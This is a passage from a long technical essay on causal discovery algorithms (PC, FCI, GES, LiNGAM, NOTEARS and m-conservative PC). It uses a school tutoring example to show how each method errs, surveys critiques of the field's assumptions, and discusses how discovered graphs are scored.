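PC's output gives no sign of the mistake. The wrong diagram implies that Tutoring and Exam are associated when nothing is held fixed, when Skill is held fixed, and when both Skill and Recommendation are held fixed. All three associations appear in the school's data (the last partial correlation is −0.20), so running the extra tests that PC skipped would usually support the wrong diagram. A teacher who knows when the school tested Skill would spot the error at once.

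A larger sample makes this error rarer. With 1,000 students, the test misses the association only about 6% of the time. With 300 students, using a stricter 1% significance level raises the miss rate to about three in four.

The opposite error, finding an association that isn't there, doesn't become rarer with more data. At a 5% test level, one dataset in twenty will show a false association between Skill and Recommendation given the other two variables. In those datasets, PC keeps all six links, and 24 diagrams remain instead of ten. The proof that PC finds the right class in large samples requires the test level to shrink as the sample grows. *PAIR-CI* (2026) corrects an earlier version of its own argument on this point.

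Weak effects cause trouble even in simpler systems. *How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) considers a chain X → Y → Z with coefficients of 0.2. The correlation between X and Z is about 0.04, and with 1,000 cases a 5% test misses it roughly three times in four. When the test misses it, PC removes the link between X and Z in its first round, treats Y as a collider and reverses the arrow between Y and Z. A commenter on the rain-and-sprinkler post explains that, to decide whether Y is a collider, the algorithm has to distinguish zero from the product of two effects, which is very small when both effects are small. The post's example worked because rain wets a pavement almost every time. The commenter doubts that social science offers many relations that strong.

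Checking PC's final graph against its own tests can reveal some errors. Faltenbacher and colleagues also describe a system in which X raises Y directly and lowers it by the same amount through Z and then W. The two effects cancel, so PC finds X and Y independent and deletes their link. It returns the chain X − Z − W − Y, in which X and Y ought to be associated, contradicting the test that removed their link. Faltenbacher and colleagues propose reporting the share of PC's tests that agree with its final graph. A share below one shows that a test or an assumption failed. A share of one proves little, since the school's wrong diagram would also have a share of one.

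The order of the variables in the data file can also affect the result, because deleting a link early changes which tests PC runs later. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a version called PC-stable, which finishes all the tests that condition on the same number of variables before it updates the lists of linked variables.

### A version that marks its doubts

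A recent algorithm goes further and leaves doubtful arrows undirected. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts from an older variant of PC called conservative PC. Standard PC stops testing a pair as soon as it finds one set of variables that separates them. Conservative PC tests every set drawn from the pair's neighbours, and if some of the separating sets imply a collider and others don't, it marks the triple as ambiguous.

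The new algorithm, m-conservative PC, first estimates which pairs of variables remain associated when all the others are held fixed, then uses that network to choose the sets to test. An early wrong deletion can therefore no longer prevent a later test that matters. The setting m determines how far from each pair the algorithm looks. A larger m allows weaker assumptions about cancelling effects, but the number of tests grows extremely fast, and Jahn and colleagues recommend m = 1.

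Two more rules make the output consistent. If marking one triple as ambiguous would conflict with the direction of another, the algorithm marks both. It also marks the triples along any path that contradicts an independence it has found. In the cancelling example, the second rule would leave the chain from X to Y ambiguous.

Jahn and colleagues prove that the expected share of false discoveries in the output is at most (Δ + 1) × α + p, where α is the test level, Δ is the largest number of links that any variable has in the true diagram, and p is the chance that the first step misses an association. In the school example, Tutoring and Exam have three links each, so a limit of 5% requires α to be at most 0.0125 even if the first step never misses an association. The proof assumes linear relations, normal noise, causal sufficiency and a much weaker form of faithfulness than PC needs.

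The guarantee covers only false discoveries, which Jahn and colleagues define as associations that the output implies but the true diagram rules out. The school's true diagram rules out only one association, between Skill and Recommendation given the other two variables, and the wrong diagram with its arrows into Skill rules it out too. By this measure the wrong diagram contains no false discoveries, although two of its arrows point backwards. The algorithm protects a researcher against reporting a connection that doesn't exist, but not against missing a connection and drawing other arrows backwards as a result.

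Because it is cautious, it also left many causal directions ambiguous when run on measurements from a laboratory light tunnel whose causal structure is known. Jahn and colleagues suggest treating such output as a starting point for experiments.

### Other algorithms

Other algorithms drop one of PC's assumptions or use information in the data that PC ignores.

| Algorithm | Main assumptions | Output |
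|---|---|---|
| PC | Markov condition, faithfulness, causal sufficiency, no loops | one equivalence class |
| FCI | Markov condition, faithfulness, no loops | a broader class that allows hidden common causes |
| GES | the same as PC, and a suitable score | one equivalence class |
| LiNGAM | causal sufficiency, no loops, linear effects, at most one normal noise term | one diagram with coefficients |
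| Additive noise models | causal sufficiency, no loops, noise that is added to a (usually curved) effect | one diagram |
| NOTEARS | causal sufficiency, no loops, linear effects, nearly equal noise variances | one diagram with coefficients |

### FCI and hidden common causes

Fast Causal Inference (FCI) begins like PC, by deleting links between variables that some test finds independent. It then allows for the possibility that an association comes from something nobody measured, which requires more kinds of mark. Zhu, Tay and Zhang (2026), in *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, list four:

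- A → B: A causes B.
- A o→ B: A causes B, or a hidden variable causes both, or both are true.
- A ↔ B: neither causes the other, and a hidden variable causes both.
- A o–o B: the data leave the relation undecided.

This example adapts one from Glymour and colleagues to the school. Suppose tutoring has no effect on exam scores, but having ambitious parents, which nobody recorded, increases both Tutoring and Exam. The school raffles free tutoring places and randomly assigns students to a quiet or noisy exam room. It records Raffle, Tutoring, Exam and Room.

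Raffle is associated with Tutoring but not with Exam, so Tutoring is a collider between them and the link between Tutoring and Exam has an arrowhead at Tutoring. Room is associated with Exam but not with Tutoring, so the same link also has an arrowhead at Exam. An arrow in a DAG can't point both ways, but FCI can output Tutoring ↔ Exam, which reveals the hidden common cause without any data on parents. If tutoring did work, winning the raffle would raise marks, and the output would show only that Exam doesn't cause Tutoring.

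FCI can also rule out a hidden common cause. In the pavement example, nothing unmeasured can affect both wetness and slipperiness. If something did, holding wetness fixed would open a path from rain through that hidden cause to slipperiness, so rain and slipperiness would stay associated.

With the original school records, FCI returns the same five links as PC, with a circle at both ends of each. The analyst would learn that Skill and Recommendation aren't directly connected, but nothing about the direction of the five links.

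### GES and whole-diagram scores

Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) compares whole diagrams by a score instead of running a series of tests. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion, which measures how well a diagram fits the data and subtracts a penalty of half the natural logarithm of n for each coefficient, where n is the number of cases. The penalty is needed because adding an arrow never makes the fit worse. The backwards pavement network also gets a larger penalty than the true network, because it needs nine numbers to describe the same probabilities instead of eight.

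GES starts with no arrows. It repeatedly adds whichever arrow improves the score most, moving from one equivalence class to another, until no addition helps. Then it removes arrows in the same way. If the assumptions hold, GES finds the true class in large samples, as PC does.

GES doesn't base everything on one test, as PC does, but it can also miss a weak association. With 300 students, each extra coefficient lowers a diagram's score by 2.85 points. If the sample correlations equaled the true ones, adding the link between Tutoring and Exam would improve the fit of the wrong diagram by only 1.86 points. The wrong diagram, which has arrows into Skill, would therefore score better than the true one. With about 500 students or more, the true diagram scores better.

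GES also tends to add links that don't belong and then fail to remove them. Ejaz and Bareinboim found in *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) that always taking the best-scoring step contributes to this. Their version doesn't link two variables if the score indicates that they are independent given some set of other variables. In their experiments, it ran up to ten times faster than GES and made as few as half the errors in the diagram.

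### Clues in the noise

The *shape* of the data sometimes shows which of two variables is the cause, even though their correlation can't. Suppose X is 1 or −1 depending on a coin toss, the noise is 1 or −1 depending on another, and Y = X + noise. The four equally likely cases are:

| X | Noise | Y | Error when predicting Y from X | Error when predicting X from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
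| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The best linear prediction of Y is X, and the errors are 1 or −1 whatever X is. The best linear prediction of X is half of Y. Its errors are uncorrelated with Y but still depend on it: they are zero when Y is 2 or −2 and never zero when Y is 0. Only the true direction gives errors independent of the supposed cause.

LiNGAM, the *linear non-Gaussian acyclic model*, which Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006, extends this idea to many variables. One version, DirectLiNGAM, looks for a variable that is independent of the errors left after using it to predict each of the others. The algorithm puts that variable first in the causal order, subtracts its influence from the rest, and repeats. In the school example, it would place Skill first, then Tutoring, Exam and Recommendation, without using the dates. It would then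 estimate the coefficients, including the 0.30, without assuming faithfulness.

This works only if the noise isn't normal. With normal noise, the errors are independent of the predictor in both directions, so they no longer show which direction is right. The school's equations specify the variance of the noise but not its shape, so we can't tell from them whether LiNGAM would succeed. Glymour and colleagues argue that normal distributions should be rare, because a sum of independent influences is exactly normal only if each of them is. But a sum of many influences can come very close to normal, and then the algorithm needs a lot of data to detect the asymmetry. Zhu and colleagues cite a review of 693 distributions from psychological studies in which only 5.5% were strictly normal. They also report that LiNGAM typically needs at least 1,000 cases to reliably recover a medium-sized diagram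 with moderate effects.

*Additive noise models* use the curve in a relation to tell cause from effect, and they work even if the noise is normal. Suppose marks rise steeply over the first few hours of tutoring and then level off, with the same amount of chance variation throughout. If an analyst predicts marks from hours, the errors are equally large everywhere. But when predicting hours from marks, the size of the errors depends on the mark, because a low mark narrows the hours down well while a high mark could follow from ten hours or thirty.

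To find the causal direction, an analyst fits a curve each way and tests which one leaves errors independent of the predictor. Huber advises fitting the curves on one half of the data and testing on the other, so that the same chance patterns don't influence both steps. The method can mislead if the noise isn't additive. For example, if marks vary more among students with more tutoring, even the true direction fails the test.

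### NOTEARS and continuous optimisation

GES moves between diagrams in separate steps because an arrow is either there or not. *DAGs with NO TEARS* (Zheng, Aragam and colleagues, 2018) turned the search into a smooth optimisation problem that standard numerical software can solve. Its method, NOTEARS, starts with a table W of coefficients, one for every possible arrow in each direction. It adjusts them all at once to minimise the squared errors in predicting each variable from the others, plus a penalty on large coefficients that pushes unnecessary ones towards zero.

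Without a further condition, the best solution would be full of loops, since every variable helps to predict the others. The main idea of the paper is a formula that measures how far W is from having none:

```
h(W) = trace of exp(W ∘ W) − d
```

Here d is the number of variables, W ∘ W is the table with every coefficient squared, exp is the matrix exponential and the trace is the sum of the diagonal. The formula adds up the strengths of all routes from a variable back to itself, giving less weight to longer ones. It is zero if there are no loops and positive otherwise. With two variables, h is 0.063 if the coefficient is 0.5 in each direction, and zero if either coefficient is zero. Because h changes smoothly, an optimiser can calculate which small change to the coefficients would weaken the loops. At the end, NOTEARS sets small coefficients to zero and returns a single diagram.

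The algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best-scoring diagram, and the best-scoring diagram may not be the true one. With least squares, the true diagram scores best if all the noise terms have about the same variance, but otherwise another diagram can score better. In the school example, adding up the variance that each equation leaves unexplained gives 1 + 0.64 + 0.48 + 0.20 = 2.32 for the true diagram. A diagram in which Recommendation causes Tutoring and Exam, and these two cause Skill, gives 1 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.48 = 2.20. Lower is better, so least squares ranks this diagram above the true one, even though it puts the teacher's letter first and the student's prior skill last.

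The units of measurement cause this. Every variable in the school has variance 1, so the noise variances range from 0.20 to 1. If the school rescaled its variables so that all four noise terms had the same variance, the true diagram would have the lowest total.

In *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023) simulated data with equal noise variances. After they standardised the data for diagrams with 50 variables and an average of four links each, the largest noise variance was about 2,000 times the smallest. They conclude that the failure of NOTEARS on standardised data is unsurprising, because the guarantee behind its score no longer applies. Ni concludes that standardising data for such a method is a modelling choice, not a harmless preparation. Measuring the exam in percentage points instead of standard deviations doesn't change what causes what, but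 it can change the diagram that NOTEARS returns.

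## Can data alone settle the graph?

The case for letting an algorithm find the causal graph has four premises:

1. The Markov condition holds, so the true diagram determines which independences must appear in the data.
2. Faithfulness holds, so no independence in the data comes from effects that cancel.
3. Either no hidden variable causes two or more of the measured ones, or the algorithm can recognise when one does, as FCI tries to.
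4. The sample is large enough for the tests to give the right answers.

If all four are true, PC and FCI get as close to the true diagram as independences allow. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved this, and their critics mostly accept the proof but dispute the assumptions. The strongest criticism is from the statistician Larry Wasserman, who calls causal discovery "statistically impossible despite the large number of papers on the topic" in his lecture notes, *Causal inference* (unrelated to Gelman's post of the same name).

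### The Markov condition

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright rejects the first premise. She imagines a factory whose process for making a chemical works on 80% of the days it runs, purely by chance, and releases a pollutant whenever it works. The factory causes both the chemical and the pollutant, so the Markov condition requires the two to be independent on days when the factory runs. They would then appear together on 64% of those days (0.8 × 0.8), but they appear together on 80%.

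Glymour (1999), in *Rabbit Hunting*, replies that this factory exists only in Cartwright's imagination. The condition must hold in any system without feedback if each variable depends only on its direct causes and on independent outside influences. He challenges readers to find a violation using light bulbs, batteries or household chemicals. He thinks apparent exceptions come from mistakes such as leaving out a common cause, merging different values of a variable or mixing different kinds of system.

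Cartwright's example fits this diagnosis. If the diagram includes a variable for whether the process worked that day, the chemical and the pollutant are independent once its value is known. But the dataset may not include that variable. An analyst can always restore the Markov condition by adding common causes to the diagram, while an algorithm has only the variables in the dataset.

### Hidden common causes

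Wasserman's main example has two measured variables, the income of a person's parents during that person's childhood and the person's own income at 50. The later income can't affect the earlier one. Unmeasured factors, which he treats as a single variable U, may affect either income or both. This leaves three possible arrows (U to each income, and parents' income to the person's own), each of which may be present or absent, so there are eight possible diagrams.

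If the two incomes are associated, five of the diagrams fit. Some include an effect of parents' income and some don't, so a discovery algorithm correctly draws no conclusion about it. If the incomes are independent, the algorithm infers that parents' income has no effect. The diagram with all three arrows could also produce independence if the effect of parents' income exactly cancelled the association through U, but the faithfulness assumption excludes that case.

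Wasserman objects that no sample can show that a correlation is exactly zero. Suppose parents' income raises the child's income by 0.40 standard deviations. Suppose also that long working hours raise some parents' income and lower their child's later income, which adds an association of −0.38. The two don't cancel exactly, so faithfulness holds, and the net correlation is 0.02. But a test at the 5% level needs about 20,000 people to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation that small. With 1,000 people, the test would miss it nine times in ten, and the algorithm would report that parents' income has no effect.

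A larger sample solves the problem only for this hidden cause. If the net correlation were 0.002, the test would need about two million people. However large the sample, some hidden cause could bring the correlation close enough to zero to mislead the algorithm. Wasserman concludes that the only valid confidence interval for the effect contains every number, and that researchers must either measure the confounders or run a randomised study.

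A defender of discovery could answer that such a close cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. Robins and Wasserman respond, in *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association Without Background Knowledge*, that the alternative, in which the variables have no unmeasured common cause, may also be unlikely. They show that the proof by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines implicitly assumes a reasonable chance of it. If that chance is small relative to the sample size, the data can't identify causal relations, even if faithfulness holds. They think this is the case in epidemiology, economics and social science, where there are so many possible common causes that at least one probably affects both variables.

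A rough calculation shows why sample size matters. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the two incomes have no hidden common cause and no effect on each other, which would make their correlation exactly zero. Otherwise, the economist considers every correlation from −1 to 1 equally likely. If 10,000 people show no correlation, that result is about 80 times as probable under the first possibility as under the second. This raises the probability of the first possibility from 0.1% to only about 7%. The factor of 80 grows with the square root of the sample size, so reaching 89% would take about 100 million people.

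Robins and Wasserman conclude that observational studies can never reliably establish or rule out small causal effects. They add that even a large association doesn't justify a causal conclusion without knowledge of the subject.

Wasserman is most suspicious of a claim about three variables. Suppose X happens before Y and Y before Z, neighbouring variables are associated, and X and Z are independent given Y. According to him, the logic of discovery then implies that X causes Y, that Y causes Z and that there are no confounders in the universe. FCI's conclusion would be weaker. It would allow for a hidden cause of X and Y, since that would leave the independence intact. But it would still rule out a hidden cause of both Y and Z, as it did for the wet and slippery pavement, which is a lot to conclude from one independence.

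Wasserman's argument for impossibility goes too far, though, when he reasons that nobody can estimate causal effects because they depend on unobserved variables. In Pearl's smoking example, an analyst with data on tar can estimate the effect of smoking without measuring the gene. But the analyst has to know that smoking causes cancer only through tar, so this method doesn't help an algorithm that has only the data.

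### Effects that cancel

Faithfulness seems a mild assumption because exact cancellation requires perfectly matched coefficients. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that such cancellation has probability zero if the coefficients come from a smooth distribution, meaning one that doesn't favour any exact value.

Cartwright and Glymour debated this question using an experiment in Texas and Georgia. Researchers randomly chose newly released prisoners to receive monthly payments for six months through the state unemployment commission. After a year, their rearrest rate was the same as that of prisoners who received nothing. The project's leaders concluded that payments reduce crime. They reasoned that the payments had discouraged people from working and that unemployment leads to crime, so the money must also have prevented as much crime as the added unemployment caused. The sociologist Hans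 Zeisel resigned from the project's committee in protest because he thought the obvious explanation was that the payments had no effect.

Glymour's methods favour Zeisel's explanation. Cartwright objected that nobody could choose between the two explanations without finding out whether unemployment causes reoffending. Glymour replied that her position would make research impossible, because anyone can propose a hidden influence that exactly cancels an observed one, and social experiments nearly always change something besides the intended treatment. If researchers took exact cancellation seriously, no experiment could show that a treatment does nothing.

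This is a good answer if the cancellation would have to be a coincidence, but some systems cancel effects by design. A thermostat turns up the heating just enough to offset cold weather. Indoor temperature is then almost independent of outdoor temperature, and an algorithm could conclude that cold weather doesn't cool houses.

A cause can also be independent of its effect without any opposing effects. Suppose two people each set their own light switch by tossing a fair coin, and the light is on when the switches are in different positions. The light is then independent of each switch on its own, so PC would delete the links between the light and both switches in its first round of tests.

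Zhang and Spirtes, in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, examine when data can reveal that faithfulness has failed. A failure among three variables that are all linked to one another can be impossible to detect. In the version of the school that gives tutoring mainly to weak students, Tutoring and Exam are uncorrelated and Skill is correlated with both. The wrong diagram, Tutoring → Skill ← Exam, fits those correlations perfectly, so they cannot reveal the mistake.

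If no effect is exactly zero, as Gelman believes, more data can make PC's output less informative. The true diagram would have an arrow between every pair of variables, so there would be no independences to find. Suppose Skill has a direct effect of 0.01 on Recommendation in the school. With 1,000 students, PC would probably miss the effect and return the five links it found before. With about 33,000, it would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect and keeping all six links, which leaves 24 possible diagrams instead of ten.

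Glymour would probably be content with the smaller sample's answer. He tells Cartwright that an inquiry would be "a triumph" if it found the main causes of a social phenomenon and neglected the small ones. That is reasonable if weak associations always mean weak effects, but in the parents' income example an effect of 0.40 produces a correlation of 0.02.

### How much data is enough

PC and FCI are proven to be pointwise consistent, which means that for any one faithful system, the chance of a wrong answer falls to zero as the sample grows without limit. But the sample size needed depends on the system, which is what the analyst is trying to discover. With a *uniformly* consistent method, some sample size would keep the chance of a serious error low whatever the true system is.

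Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, explain that the Markov condition and faithfulness aren't enough for uniform consistency if the time order is unknown or hidden causes are possible. Robins and three colleagues, including Scheines and Spirtes, had proved this in 2000. Glymour acknowledges in his reply to Cartwright that the convergence isn't uniform.

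PC found every arrow in the pavement example, and Zhang and Spirtes use an example with the same arrows. The table gives a linear version with invented numbers, in which rain and the sprinkler each affect wetness only weakly. In the rival diagram, slipperiness affects wetness, and rain and the sprinkler affect both.

| | Wetness causes slipperiness | Slipperiness causes wetness |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of rain and sprinkler | 0 | 0 |
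| Correlation of rain (or sprinkler) and wetness | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Correlation of rain (or sprinkler) and slipperiness | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Correlation of wetness and slipperiness | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Effect of wetness on slipperiness | 0.50 | 0 |

Both systems are faithful to their diagrams. To tell them apart, PC tests whether rain and slipperiness are independent given wetness. In the rival system, their partial correlation given wetness is 0.012, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 58,000 cases. If the 0.06 in the table were 0.051, the same chance would require nearly six million cases.

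Zhang and Spirtes propose two stronger assumptions that would solve this. The first, *strong faithfulness*, requires every association the diagram implies to be larger than a fixed amount, λ. PC and FCI are then uniformly consistent, even if there are hidden common causes. The second is that a small partial correlation between two variables always means a small direct effect. It allows weak arrows, so the algorithm must sometimes return "no conclusion". Zhang and Spirtes point out that social scientists already assume something like the second when they drop insignificant variables from a regression and interpret the rest causally.

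Strong faithfulness can fail often. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, imagine drawing each coefficient at random between −1 and 1, with a noise variance of 1 for every variable. They then calculate how often a system contains at least one association that PC relies on but that is weaker than λ. Their formulas give these minimum shares for ten variables:

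| Diagram | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A tree, with one route between any two variables | 9% | 61% |
| A ring | 25% | 95% |
| One cause that affects one outcome through eight mediators | over 99% | over 99% |

A 5% test with about 400 cases misses a correlation of 0.1 half the time, so the right-hand column is relevant to many real studies. The figures for the tree are the least worrying, because a near-violation there is just a weak arrow, which Uhler and colleagues compare to a small coefficient that a regression would miss too. The other two diagrams have several routes between variables, and the associations along those routes can also nearly cancel.

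A wider range of coefficients would lower the shares. One near-violation doesn't make the whole output wrong, but it can cause more errors than a single missing link, as PC's error with 300 students showed.

Knowing the time order avoids much of this trouble. Uhler and colleagues note that with three variables in a known order, an analyst can test whether each coefficient is zero. In the school, PC's weakest association was the −0.11 between Tutoring and Exam given Recommendation. Someone who knows that the letter comes last wouldn't run that test, but would hold only Skill fixed and get a partial correlation of 0.33.

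In large, dense diagrams, the sets of variables that make two others independent are also rare. Suppose A and B have no arrow between them but share a neighbour, C. The set held fixed must leave out C if C is a collider between them, and include it otherwise. Each shared neighbour therefore rules out half of the possible sets. Skill and Recommendation share two neighbours, and only one of the four possible sets separates them. With ten shared neighbours, at most one set in 1,024 would work. If a test missed a real association 1% of the time, running all 1,024 tests would produce about ten false findings of independence and at most one true one.

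PC would run fewer tests, but it would stop at the first independence it found, which might well be a false one.

### The dispute over successes

These objections would matter less if the algorithms had a good record. David Freedman, who criticised Pearl's smoking example, and the philosopher Paul Humphreys reviewed the 1993 book by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines in *The Grand Leap* (2009, reprinted from 1996). They wrote that advocates of the algorithms "have no real success stories to report". Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (1997) defended their work in *Reply to Humphreys and Freedman's review of causation, prediction, and search*, but Freedman and Humphreys (1999) maintained in *Are there algorithms that discover causal structure?* that the theorems have no implications for samples of realistic size and that the book's examples suggest failure.

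In the same volume of the journal, Glymour listed five cases in which independent evidence had supported an algorithm's result. The best example concerns *Spartina* grass in the Cape Fear estuary. From 45 samples and 14 measured variables, the program identified acidity as the only direct influence on how much grass grew. The biologist who collected the data believed that salt mattered too, and regressions gave conflicting results. Glymour's group then obtained the biologist's doctoral thesis, which reported a randomised greenhouse experiment. In that experiment, acidity affected growth, but salt had no effect when acidity was held constant.

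In another case, Glymour's group had people's scores on seven psychological tests and a total that was supposed to combine all seven. The program correctly identified the four tests that had not gone into the total. A regression had identified only two.

Another case is much weaker. The program predicted that admitting students with higher test scores would reduce a university's dropout rate. After Carnegie Mellon changed its scholarship rules, test scores rose and dropout fell. But there was no comparison group, and many other things can change at a university over several years.

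The grass study is evidence against the claim that there were no successes, and it used a small sample. The objection about the theorems remains, because they give no reason to expect a correct answer from 45 samples. Five successes chosen by one of the method's inventors also don't show how often the method fails.

Glymour adds that the programs often report that nothing can be inferred from social data, such as the data behind *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book on intelligence and social class. This is a fair reply to the objection that the programs turn every association into a cause. But they would give no such warning in the example of parents' income, because they would treat the independence as real.

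### Colliders and the links between variables

Many people first learned about causal discovery from *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models*, a post by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong. He invents a survey of 422,742 people that records whether they are overweight, whether they exercise and whether they use the website Reddit. Exercise is associated with both weight and Reddit use, but about 14% of people use Reddit in both the overweight group and the rest. Yudkowsky concludes that weight and Reddit use both affect exercise, and that exercise affects neither. This makes exercise a collider, like the wet pavement.

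The result is fragile. The exact shares are 13.8% of overweight people and 14.1% of others, and the sample is so large that a test at the 5% level rejects independence. PC would therefore keep all three links and draw no arrows. To reach Yudkowsky's conclusion, someone has to decide that a correlation of about 0.003 is really zero.

In a later discussion on LessWrong, one participant argued that looking for colliders rarely works in practice, and that many readers had taken the idea from Yudkowsky. John Wentworth, a researcher who writes on the forum, replied that the mistake was mostly one of emphasis. He thinks finding which variables are directly linked eliminates most of the possible models, and researchers can then work out the directions fairly easily by experimenting on those few variables. He also thinks Bayesian comparison of whole models has a large advantage over independence tests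 when there are many variables.

The invented survey supports Wentworth's second point. The Bayesian information criterion, which approximates such a comparison, subtracts about 6.5 points per extra coefficient at this sample size. Linking weight to Reddit use improves the fit by only about 2.2 points, so the best-scoring graph omits that link and includes the collider. A test with a stricter significance level would give the same result, but the criterion's penalty increases automatically as the sample grows.

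The score doesn't make weak associations easier to detect. With 300 students, the school diagram with the arrows into Skill still scored higher than the true one, but only by about one point, or odds of less than three to one. An analyst who reports those odds would still consider the true diagram, while PC would discard it.

The school example also supports part of Wentworth's first point. By deleting one link, PC reduced 543 diagrams to ten. The effect of tutoring in those ten still ranges from −0.11 to 0.60, so the school needs to know the directions of the remaining links. Someone in the discussion similarly objected that directions are hard to find if experiments are too expensive or unethical.

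Wentworth's approach suits fields such as genetics, where researchers can test the most promising candidates. Bühlmann (2013), in *High-dimensional graphical modeling and causal inference*, largely agrees, although he helped to calculate how often strong faithfulness fails. He says that nobody can confirm a causal claim without randomised experiments, but that these methods still do better than "proceeding naively".

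Every model in the comparison leaves out hidden causes such as the parents' ambition, so neither the links nor the Bayesian score accounts for them.

### Limiting false discoveries

The most recent response to the worry about near-cancellation is m-conservative PC, an algorithm by Jahn and colleagues. Its limit on false discoveries holds under a much weaker condition than faithfulness. When an arrow runs from one variable to another and all the other variables are held fixed, the direct effect creates an association between the two, and so does holding their common effects fixed. The condition requires only that these two contributions don't cancel exactly.

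For the arrow from Tutoring to Exam, the direct contribution is the coefficient divided by the noise variance of Exam, 0.3 / 0.48 = 0.625. The only common effect of Tutoring and Exam is Recommendation, which contributes 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.20 = 1.25 in the opposite direction. The two contributions differ in size, so they don't cancel and the condition holds.

If m is 1, the condition must hold for every arrow. If m is larger, the condition is allowed to fail for small groups of arrows. If m is large enough, the algorithm runs every possible test and needs no faithfulness assumption. That takes 11,520 tests for ten variables and about 50 million for twenty. Jahn and colleagues simulated 1,000 random systems with ten variables. Near-violations of ordinary faithfulness were very common, but near-violations of their condition were rare when m was 2.

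This partly answers Freedman and Humphreys, because the limit holds for samples of any size. The limit still requires tests with accurate false-alarm rates and a first step that rarely misses an association. That step could miss an association that is nearly cancelled. If there are few enough variables, an analyst can avoid this risk by skipping the step and running every test.

The guarantee doesn't contradict Wasserman, because Jahn and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes. Missing links also don't count as errors under the guarantee, so the algorithm could leave the two incomes unlinked without making a false discovery, even though parents' income has an effect of 0.40.

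## Judging what an algorithm returns

Jahn and colleagues' limit covers only false discoveries. Anyone using a discovered graph also needs to know how many links it misses and how many arrows it reverses. Researchers usually find out by running the algorithm on data from a system whose true graph (the ground truth) they know, then scoring the result. The scores are easy to compute but hard to interpret, because an algorithm can score well by guessing or by exploiting a quirk of the test data.

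### Scores for links, arrows and effects

The simplest scores ignore the direction of the arrows. *Precision* is the share of the returned links that belong to the true graph, and *recall* is the share of the true links that the algorithm returned. Many papers combine the two into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum.

*Structural Hamming distance* is the number of arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn the returned graph into the true one. *Structural intervention distance* measures how well the returned graph predicts the effects of interventions. It is the number of ordered pairs of variables for which adjusting for the first variable's direct causes in that graph gives the wrong effect of the first on the second. Lower is better for both.

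Three wrong diagrams of the school get these scores:

| Diagram | Precision | Recall | Hamming distance | Intervention distance (out of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra arrow from Skill to Recommendation | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| The tutoring company's, with Tutoring → Skill | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 6 |
| One that PC allowed after missing a link with 300 students (Tutoring → Recommendation → Exam, and both Tutoring and Exam → Skill) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 4 | 11 |

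PC's diagram has perfect precision but gets 11 of the 12 effects wrong. Its Hamming distance is hardly better than the 5 that a diagram with no arrows would get. The extra arrow and the reversed arrow add the same amount to the Hamming distance, but the reversed arrow makes half of the estimates wrong and the extra arrow makes none wrong.

Papers also differ in what they count as a correct link. *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching* (2023) counts a link as correct if the true graph joins the same two variables, whichever way the arrow points, and scores the causal order separately. PC's wrong diagram would get an F1 score of 0.89 by that definition, which can look reassuring to a reader who assumes that the score includes the direction of the arrows.

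Another approach is to score the predictions made from an algorithm's output. In *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data*, Brouillard, Squires and colleagues (2025) distinguish predicting new passive data from predicting the results of an intervention the algorithm has not seen, and they consider predictions of unseen interventions closest to what users care about. An experiment can distinguish the tutoring company's diagram from the true one, which passive data can't do. Suppose the school picks 200 students and sets Tutoring to one unit above average for a random half and to the average for the rest. The true diagram predicts a difference of 0.30 between the two groups' average marks, the company's predicts 0.60, and PC's mistaken diagrams predict 0.64 or 0. The measured difference would be closer to 0.30 than to 0 or 0.60 about four times in five.

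Which errors matter depends on what the graph is for. Malinsky (2024), in *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection*, argues that people who use a graph to choose adjustment variables should worry most about links the algorithm wrongly removes, and should prefer dense graphs. The standard PC algorithm deletes a link unless it detects an association, whereas Malinsky's version keeps the link unless there is evidence that any association is smaller than a chosen threshold.

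In the school, PC had trouble because the association between Tutoring and Exam given Recommendation is weak, and a test on 300 students misses it about half the time. With a threshold of 0.1, Malinsky's test would wrongly delete the link between Tutoring and Exam only about 1% of the time. But it would correctly delete the link between Skill and Recommendation only about 6% of the time, so the school would nearly always get back a graph with all six links. With 1,000 students, it would delete the first link about 2% of the time and the second about 87% of the time, so a test this cautious needs a fairly large sample to be informative.

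### What guessing would score

A graph drawn at random, without using any data, can have high precision. In *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, Petersen (2024) compared 1,000 random graphs of seven links each with a true graph that has five variables and eight links. The random graphs had a median precision of 0.86 and a median recall of 0.75.

A random guess can have high precision when the true graph links most pairs of variables. If 15 of the 45 pairs among 10 variables are truly linked, someone who picks 15 pairs at random gets 15 × 15 / 45 = 5 right on average, which is a precision and a recall of 0.33. In general, the expected precision of a random guess is the share of all pairs that the true graph links, and its expected recall is the share that the guess links. In Petersen's example, 8 of 10 pairs have a link, so a random guess has an expected precision of 0.8.

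Adding links at random always raises the expected F1 score. If a five-variable graph has five true links, a random graph with five links has an expected F1 of 0.5, and a graph that links every pair scores 0.67.

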